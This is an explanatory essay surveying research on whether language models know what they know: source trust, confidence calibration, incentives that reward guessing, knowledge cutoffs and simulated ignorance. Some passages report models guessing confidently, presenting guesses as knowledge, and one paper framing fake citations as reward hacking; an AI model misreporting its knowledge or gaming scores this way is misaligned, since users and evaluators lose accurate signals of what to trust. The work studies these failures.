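A source can affect what a model learns even if the model can't name it afterwards. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, represented two sources by random strings of letters. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the source's tag and "xyz" is an invented name for Cleopatra. They also trained it on questions and answers about the invented names. The answers always agreed with the definitions that had one tag and never with those that had the other.

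In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new names, without questions and answers. The definitions were equally accurate whichever tag they carried, but the model later answered more questions correctly about names that had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It was larger when the tag had been a more consistent guide to accuracy. It also grew with model size, first becoming noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

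One result complicates the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. When the researchers asked directly whom a name referred to, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this. The model had evidently learned to treat the two familiar sources differently, but not to prefer the reliable source to a new one.

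It is also unclear whether the model kept a record of each definition's source. The tag might have changed how strongly the model learned a definition, which would need no lasting record of the source. Alternatively, the model might have stored all the definitions and relied on some more than others when answering, which would require some trace of the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider both explanations.

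The closest evidence from pretraining comes from experiments with source labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that when each document was preceded by its full web address, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion. Labels giving the document's quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other kinds of label can also help if they are detailed enough, but that combining two helpful kinds brings no further gain. The benefit of web addresses may have little to do with learning which sites are reliable, since quality scores give a model similar information directly and didn't help. That would fit the finding by Gao and colleagues that scrambled domain names work as well as real ones.

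## Does a model's confidence show what it knows?

A model might be able to tell how well it knows a fact even if it has no usable record of where or when it learned it. In people, this ability is called metamemory. The nearest equivalent in a model is its confidence, which can be good or bad in two separate ways.

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right:

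| | Confidence in its six right answers | Confidence in its four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 0.37 | 1.0 |

To get the calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

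Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. For Model B, this is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 0.37.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Although Model B expresses high confidence in every answer, a user who learned to distrust anything below 95% would catch every mistake.

Real models tend to look like a weaker version of Model B. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that every model they tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, but most predicted their own successes better than chance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and four models overestimated how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions. Only the people lowered their estimates when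 asked afterwards how they had done.

### Where the number comes from

Researchers can measure confidence from the probabilities a model computes for its next token. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability of the letter it chose. Confidence in open answers is harder to measure, because the model may divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Jonas Reuter", "Mr Reuter" and "It's Reuter".

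Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one.

A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it gives an answer. If a model gives "Reuter" a probability of 0.7, about seven of ten samples should name Reuter. But when someone asks how sure it is, the model generates a new answer, which may not be "70%".

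Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They showed a model its own proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Larger models did fairly well at both, though the trained predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of question. The predictions also rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the context, so they reflected whether the model could answer using the context as well as its memory.

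### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues looked for mechanisms inside a model that might produce such judgements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each active on only some inputs. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features were active when the model processed the name of an athlete, film, city or song it could recall facts about, and others were active for names it didn't recognise.

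Strengthening the "unknown" features could make a model refuse to answer questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" ones could make it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

This resembles the early stage of the human feeling of knowing, which depends on familiar wording. In both cases the signal responds to the name in the question, and recognizing the name is separate from knowing the answer. A port authority would be familiar to a model that had processed thousands of pages about its docks and ferries, even if none of those pages named its chair.

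In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced an error of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Features for a familiar name had apparently suppressed the model's default tendency to say that it couldn't answer.

### What recent measurements found

The most detailed recent comparison of confidence measures is by Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models that answered without first reasoning in text took two multiple-choice tests and rated their confidence in each answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

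| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.51–0.68 |
| Confidence stated on a ten-step labelled scale | 0.53–0.65 |

Stated numbers were sometimes useless. On one test, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

In a separate step that the confidence question had not mentioned, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across eight models, including four reasoning models. For token probabilities, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

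That gap could be an artefact. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict abstention very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of whether the model is right. Kumaran therefore took the ratings on the labelled scale and removed everything that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. If token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about whether it is right, as the test assumes, then stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by an answer, regardless of the evidence for it.

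The model's internal state showed a similar pattern. Just after Gemma 4 gave an answer, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as combining the three outward measures. At least on these questions, the probe did not find much hidden knowledge about which answers were wrong.

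Token probabilities lose their advantage over stated confidence in reasoning models. The reasoning may have resolved most of the uncertainty by the time the model writes the letter of its final answer. In four of the seven comparisons where Kumaran had both measures, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did.

A much smaller model shows a wider gap between stated confidence and internal state. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B got 57.2% of questions right but gave the highest confidence rating 97.7% of the time. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its last layer scored 0.805.

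Ten repeated samples scored 0.999 in the same experiment, but that figure is misleading because it seems to come from counting how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key. It therefore mostly confirms that this model is consistent, since all ten answers were right for 48.2% of a set of 2,000 questions and all ten were wrong for 36.5%. A user can see only whether the answers agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

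Repeated sampling is less useful without an answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between samples correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "True". With so few questions, those differences could be due to chance, and none of the measures was reliable enough to be used alone to decide when the model should abstain.

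*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that how researchers compare the measures can also change which one looks better, even when the answers are the same. This may explain some of the contradictory results in earlier work.

Some of a model's confidence may reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than the model's own gaps. Ratings based only on general difficulty would still be right more often than chance. Moran and Whiting (2026) examined yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 frontier models and reached the conclusion in their title, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. If they are right, that would be a problem for systems that send each question to whichever model is most confident.

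### Why guessing pays

Models may also have some information about their own uncertainty and still answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it failed to learn. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model fresh from pretraining should have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should invent at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

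Developers choose training methods and models partly by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is $p$, it gets $p$ points on average for guessing and none for abstaining, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises its expected score.

Taking away $L$ points for a wrong answer changes the calculation. Guessing now earns:

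$$p - (1-p)L$$

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $L$ points, guessing has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $L/(1+L)$. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, three points above 75%, and nine points above 90%.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under ordinary scoring, with no penalty for wrong answers, it can expect 68 points if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. If each wrong answer loses a point, it can expect 60 + 8 − 32 = 36 points if it guesses and still gets 60 if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

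A 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Under the usual instructions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. The last row also suggests that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 43% of the questions it initially chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but only about one in eleven of those answers seems to have been right.

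The same thing happens with current models. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a right one adds, and abstaining leaves it unchanged. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, and gives it an overall score of 46. That implies it answered about 22% of questions wrong and abstained on about 10%, so it still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top overall score, 54, with an accuracy of at most 66%, so it was wrong on no more than about 12%.

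### Would better scoring be enough?

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main tests to include the penalty for errors in each question. The *Nature* article tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score after subtracting a point per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score.

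But stating the penalty did not make the models good at assessing their own knowledge. With a penalty equivalent to three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. To follow the rule "answer only above 75%", a model must be able to tell which of its answers exceed that threshold.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a similar objection to the whole account in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal representation of what it does and doesn't know. In their view, rewards could teach it to produce the words "I don't know", but not when they are appropriate. They propose an external system that checks each claim against a database and blocks those it can't confirm.

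The strong form of the objection conflicts with the evidence. Token probabilities and probes separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and most of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld would have been wrong. An external checker can prevent errors whether or not the model has any self-knowledge, so its success doesn't show that the model has any. The weaker form fits the evidence better. Rewards can get a model to act on its uncertainty, but this works only to the extent that its uncertainty predicts its errors.

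*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more limited criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of false answers, but analyse the training objective and don't measure how much each cause contributes. To separate the two causes, the later paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different.

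Training with the new incentives can also go wrong if the size of the rewards isn't carefully adjusted. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. Giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for an error often made models abstain too much. Most of a model's attempts early in training are wrong, so it quickly learns that abstaining is safer and may end up abstaining on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

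### Confidence from memory, reasoning and documents

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that whether a model's confidence becomes less reliable as its ability declines depends on where that ability comes from. The study compared smaller models, models with partly degraded memories, models whose reasoning was cut short, and models whose parameters were stored less precisely. It also tested models that answered from supplied evidence.

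Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration. They were much more overconfident when their trained knowledge was partial or stale than when they had no relevant knowledge or were reasoning from evidence. In some narrow ranges, a model's confidence had hardly fallen even though it had lost much of its ability.

Koriat's finding that wrong letters also raised the feeling of knowing suggests why this might happen. A model with a patchy memory of a subject likewise has more material for a fluent answer than a model that knows nothing about it. Ferrando's features fit the same explanation, since a half-known name may still count as known. But this is only an analogy, and a model whose memory researchers have deliberately damaged may not behave like an intact model with ordinary gaps.

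The finding means that a single calibration score can mislead users, because it averages over answers drawn from different sources. A model might be well calibrated when it answers from a company's documents but badly overconfident when the search finds nothing and the model answers from memory.

### Firmly learned and out of date

Even perfect calibration at the end of training would not last. Suppose a model names ten office-holders, stating 90% confidence in each answer, and gets nine right. A year later, three of those nine have left office. The model has not changed, so its answers and any measurement of its confidence are the same, but only six answers are now right.

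All three measures have this limitation because they reflect how firmly the model learned an answer. If a thousand pages in the training data list Jonas Reuter as chair of the port authority, "Reuter" will have a high token probability, ten samples will agree on it, and the model will probably state a high percentage. If Reuter left the post a month after the training data was collected, none of these measures would change.

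A change that happened shortly *before* the training data ended might lower the model's confidence in either name, because some pages would name Reuter and others Marta Lind. But the model's relative confidence in the two names depends largely on how many pages mention each. Someone who held the post for seven years will usually appear on more pages than someone appointed in the last few months, so the model may well be more confident in the outdated name.

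## Does a model know where its knowledge ends?

A model can't know what happened after its training data ends, but it could allow for what it missed. If asked who chairs the port authority, it might answer, "Jonas Reuter, as far as I know, but my information stops around 2023." This requires a rough idea of where its knowledge stops. Its developer may have supplied a date in post-training or in the instructions for the session. Otherwise, the model would have to infer the date from recalling a lot about one year and very little about the next.

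### Why there is no sharp edge

People keep writing about a month's events for years afterwards, so the last months before a training cutoff are thinly covered in the training data even if the developer leaves nothing out. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 could have learned that Marta Lind became chair in May 2023 from three years of minutes, interviews and directories. If she had taken over in May 2026 instead, it would have only a few weeks of announcements.

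Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists January 2026 as both the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the training data cutoff, which would mean that the model's knowledge does not become sparse in the final months before the cutoff.

Old text also lingers in new data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a resource such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model matches best. They took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how predictable each version was to a range of open models. Their measure, perplexity, comes from the same quantity as the training loss:

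$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\right)$$

Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, describes perplexity as how "surprised" a model is by a text. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

For models trained on the Pile, that month was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the dataset. The match was sharp because the Pile's makers included that copy three times. RedPajamas, a later open model, was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 but best matched versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 collections still contain article versions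 dating back to 2016. Filters for removing duplicates missed many of these, since two versions of an article may differ only in their citation numbers. Another dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies from other websites.

*New York Times* articles showed no such lag. Perplexity on them rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. One model can thus have several effective cutoffs, with later ones for news and earlier ones for reference pages that people copy and never update. Van Adrichem and colleagues reran the method on five more models for their study of models' sense of the current year. But perplexity measures familiarity with wording, so a model could match the 2019 version of an article best and still have learned from the news what changed in 2022.

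### Finding the edge with questions about the news

A more direct method is to ask a model about events that nobody could have predicted and see when its answers stop being right. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A model drafted about 8,400 questions from them, and the researchers kept 1,713, or about seven per week. They accepted a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024 and rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

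The model that had drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. The table shows the last such date for some of the models, and how often each declined to answer questions about later events:

| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Last measured drop | Refusals after it |
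|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Sept 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | April 2024 | Dec 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

Gemma 3 4B answered 87% of the questions past its edge, even though every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much either. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured edge. That was the stated cutoff of the older GPT-3.5, so the model may be repeating what people wrote about ChatGPT.

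Many models also had an earlier, smaller drop. For Claude Sonnet 4 it came in February 2023, when the average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect separate phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, so a change in the questions, or in web data that all the companies used, seems more likely.

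Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions before that drop and 46.8% in the period after it. If a refusal scores zero, as the grading scale implies, the questions it did answer averaged about 1.75 in both periods, so the drop came from more refusals rather than less accurate answers. We can't tell from the scores whether the model knew less about 2023 and could mostly tell which answers it lacked, or had become more reluctant to give answers it knew.

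### Newer models

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured the edge in a more recent group of models using a different kind of fact. Jia gave each model a past month and asked which way the market had gone, usually 20 times per month, then looked for the last month in which the model's tendency to recall an outcome stayed above a low threshold. Seven of the models that could do the task had an official cutoff to compare with. The measured edge was earlier for five of them:

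- GPT-5.5: June 2025, against a stated December 2025.
- Claude Sonnet 5: three months before its stated "reliable" date of January 2026.
- Claude Haiku 4.5: four months before its "reliable" date of February 2025.
- Two Gemini 2.5 models: seven to eight months before January 2025. This agrees with the mid-2024 edge that Pęzik and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash from news questions.

Llama 3.1's measured cutoff matched its stated date exactly, and GPT-5.4 mini's was a month late, which is within the method's error. The Sonnet 5 result calls for caution about Fable 5's single date, since the two models have the same stated reliable cutoff. Measured cutoffs also depend somewhat on the procedure. Changing how randomly a model sampled its answers moved one cutoff by four months.

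Jia's test predates the Claude models listed in Anthropic's *Models overview*, which have a cutoff of June 2026. It also doesn't include GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

### What a model knows and what it says it knows

All of these tests measure from outside where a model's knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the model can locate that point itself. The motivation is backtesting, which means trying a model on past dates before using it to forecast markets. The result is worthless if the model learned the outcomes in training. If models could reliably identify which outcomes they had learned, the tester could remove those.

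Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly values of series such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Each fact uses the value published at the time, without later revisions.

For example, consumer price inflation was 3.0% in June 2023. The value question offers 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. A separate recall question lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission of not knowing, which makes eight options. A model that picks 3.0% and claims to know it is right about both the value and its own knowledge. If it picks 3.0% but says it doesn't know, it has only guessed the right answer. If it picks 3.4% and claims to know it, both the value and the claim are wrong.

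A model might also get the answer right without remembering it, by repeating the previous month's figure. In this case that fails. Inflation had been 4.0% in May, and the nearest option to that is 3.4%. For 47% of the numerical facts, though, the value had moved so little that repetition would work, and Qian and colleagues left those out of the accuracy score. Interest rates needed a different control, because "unchanged" is the right answer in 78% of months. They averaged the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged months, so that always answering "unchanged" earns one third. That leaves 1,007 numerical facts with four options and 333 rate outcomes with three, and a guesser would score:

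$$\frac{1007 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 333 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{1340} \approx 0.27$$

The last two columns below split the value questions by whether the model had claimed to know the fact:

| Model | Value correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
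| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

All four larger models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know than on the others, even when Qian and colleagues compared only facts from the same period. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored not far above chance.

The gap between the 76% of questions GPT-5 answered correctly and the 38% of facts it claimed to know is a bit misleading, though. The first figure covers the 1,340 controlled facts, and the second covers all 2,226. Judging by other numbers in the paper, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its right answers must also have been lucky guesses. If it knew a share $k$ of the facts and guessed the rest with a 27% chance of being right, then $k + 0.27(1-k) = 0.76$, which makes $k$ about 67%.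 It is fairer to compare the 67% it knew with the 45% it claimed to know, which is still a large gap.

GPT-5 may have been right to disclaim some of the rest. Asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, it said it didn't know and then picked $55.51, the correct figure. People often recognise an answer they couldn't have recalled, and they might honestly call it a guess. The results for different kinds of fact fit this explanation. For share prices, where the exact figure is hard to recall, GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. For interest rate decisions, all four larger models claimed to know the answer at rates much closer to their accuracy.

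The distinction makes no difference for a backtest. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the controlled facts from the period it knew about, yet still got 75% of those right. After that period, when it could only extrapolate, it got 33% right. Removing the outcomes a model claims to know would therefore leave many that it remembers.

### Where the claims stop

Qian and colleagues defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 accuracy. They defined the end of its claimed knowledge as the last quarter in which it claimed knowledge at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

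For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff of September 2024. It disclaimed essentially all of the 231 controlled facts from after that. GPT-5 is thus good at identifying when its knowledge ends but much worse at identifying which earlier facts it knows. It may simply have learned its cutoff date, since it gives October 2024 when asked, and treated everything later as unknown, which would not require access to its own memory.

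By this measure, Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of economic data ended in the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge of data up to the first quarter of 2023. A model like this would present guesses about those seven quarters as knowledge.

The size of that gap is doubtful, however, because *LLMLagBench* puts the edge of the same model's knowledge in September 2023. The two tests cover different kinds of facts, and a model may well have learned about a shooting in 2023 without retaining that year's exchange rates. The mix of facts in FinDendro also changes in 2021, with macroeconomic values making up half of the facts before then and 71% afterwards. Llama gets only 32% of these values right, compared with 43% of all facts, so its accuracy would probably have dropped somewhat in 2021 even if its knowledge of both periods were equally good. A looser threshold still left a gap of six to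 seven quarters, but it doesn't remove the effect of the changed mix.

None of these models is a current flagship, although the paper came out in October 2026. It is still unclear whether the latest models underclaim as much as GPT-5 did.

### Can a model answer as of an earlier date?

If a model can't identify the outcomes it has learned, a tester might instead tell it to ignore them. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each value twice, first with no date and then after telling them to assume it was the last day of the month before the one being predicted. For June 2023 inflation, the model should use only information available by May 31, 2023.

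GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. Unlike the other two, DeepSeek-V3.2 made more such claims, rising from 37% to 46%. GPT-5 "predicted" Intel's January 2021 price to the cent.

A model playing someone in May 2023 is right to deny knowing the future. But if it were really answering from that position, it would also be wrong more often. With a date instruction, GPT-5 scored 83% on facts from before the point where its knowledge ends and 39% on facts from after it, whose outcomes it truly didn't know.

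*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) makes the same comparison with nine models and 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If models could follow an instruction to use only earlier knowledge, they should do no better on questions resolved before their cutoff than on questions resolved after it. Jia reports that a 52% performance gap remained.

Naming a date may even lead a model to recall the information that the date is supposed to exclude. Jia gave models real economic data from one month, labelled it with a false date 66 months away, and asked for market forecasts. When the false date was during a crisis, such as late 2008, the models tended to forecast falls regardless of the data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by false date than by true date. All six 2026 models in the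 study showed a significant effect of this kind.

### Better instructions

The wording of the instruction makes some difference. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models used less knowledge from after a given date when told to "use only information available before" that date than when told to assume that date was the present. Putting the instruction before the question also worked better than putting it after. FinDendro used the less effective wording, so its result may be somewhat worse than a careful user could get.

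In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff in a sentence before answering, recall relevant facts with their years, or do both. In the hardest test, an event after the cutoff would change the answer but isn't mentioned in the question. Restating the cutoff and then recalling facts raised GPT-4o's success rate on this test from 50.5% to 66.4% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%.

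Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate on the same questions to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the model brings up later events as it reasons, and that these then shape its answer. This is a concern for current models, many of which always reason before answering, but the one open reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS-120B, was hardly affected by the extra instruction.

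They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff set between zero and nine years before each event, so the right answer was always "no". The two steps raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, a model that answered "no" to every question whenever it was given a cutoff would score 100%, and the reported results don't include events from before the cutoff, which would expose this error.

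### Training on critiques

Ding and colleagues argue that instructions only nudge a model towards a period and don't make it check each fact against the date. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers has a related problem, because whether an answer is acceptable depends on the cutoff. For example, "Elon Musk owns Twitter" is acceptable with a 2023 cutoff but not with a 2015 one.

They therefore trained models to judge answers. GPT-5.4 received a question $x$, a cutoff $t_c$ and a candidate answer $y$, and wrote a critique $c$, which explained whether anything in the answer came from after the cutoff and ended with a verdict. A smaller model then learned to produce the critique, by minimising:

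$$-\log P_\theta(c \mid x, t_c, y)$$

In use, the smaller model answers directly and writes no critique. Ding and colleagues hoped that learning to spot later facts would also stop it from using them. They tested it on questions about events 1, 14 or 30 days after the cutoff and on encyclopedia-style articles written from an earlier date. The table gives the percentage of leaks:

| Model | Event 1 day later | Event 30 days later | Average for events | Articles |
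|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 7.2 | 22.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 5.2 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 80.8 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on critiques | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 14.0 |

This is a far larger improvement than Asai and colleagues got from prompting, but the two tests measure different things, so the numbers can't be compared directly. In Ding and colleagues' own tests, asking the untrained Qwen model to check its answer reduced event leaks to 29.5%, and fine-tuning on correct answers reduced them to 35.5%.

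A weakness of the event score is that it counts any answer that matches the later outcome as a leak, even if the model forecast it, and never counts a refusal. Some of GPT-5.4's 49.6% may be forecasting, since many outcomes are fairly clear a day ahead. The trained model's 1.6% looks too low, since a well-informed person with no knowledge of the future would surely predict more than one in sixty of the next day's events. The trained model seems to have learned to withhold predictions, which Ding and colleagues accept as a valid response but which doesn't help someone who wants a forecast.

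The articles are better evidence that the model learned something about dates. Leaks fell by about a third while the accuracy of its claims rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, so it wasn't just writing less. When Ding and colleagues used critiques that checked only factual accuracy instead, leaks stayed at 22.0%.

Neither study checks whether a restricted model forecasts about as well as one that truly doesn't know the outcome. GPT-5 failed this test in FinDendro, and a backtest depends on the model passing it.

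### Leaving the later text out

The remaining option is to train a separate model for each date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with twelve sets of web text, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each containing about 100 billion tokens. Like *TiMoE*, it sorts pages by download date, so a year's set can include older text, and each model's effective cutoff may be earlier than its labeled year.

These models are still too small to be much use as forecasters. Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version and ten models from two similar projects on FinDendro. All eleven scored between 25% and 29% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they had no detectable memory of either period.

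Larger versions need far more old text, and keeping later material out of it is hard. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model could name the US president in 1936.

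## Can a model work out today's date?

Even if a model can identify its training cutoff, it can't determine from that alone how much time has passed since. The cutoff is only the earliest that today's date could be, but a model might give it as today's date if the conversation doesn't include the date. After collecting the data, the developer has to train, test and release the model, and people then use it for months or years.

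### Estimating the present from the cutoff

A model could make a better guess by starting from the month after which its knowledge becomes sparse, $K$, and adding three corrections:

$$\text{today} \approx K + c + g + \frac{u}{2}$$

Here $c$ allows for thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff, $g$ is the gap between the cutoff and the release, and $u$ is how long people will use the model. The formula uses half of $u$ because, if use is steady, the average question arrives halfway through that period.

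Developers' own dates give rough values for these. In Jia's tests, the official cutoffs of seven models were on average about four months later than the measured ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about three months after its training cutoff and won't retire it for at least a year. Other developers have waited longer to release their models. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) quotes the cutoffs that developers write into their models' prompts. The cutoff is October 2023 for Mistral Small 3, which came out in January 2025, and June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which came out in August 2025. The three gaps between cutoff and release, of 3, 16 and 14 months, average 11.

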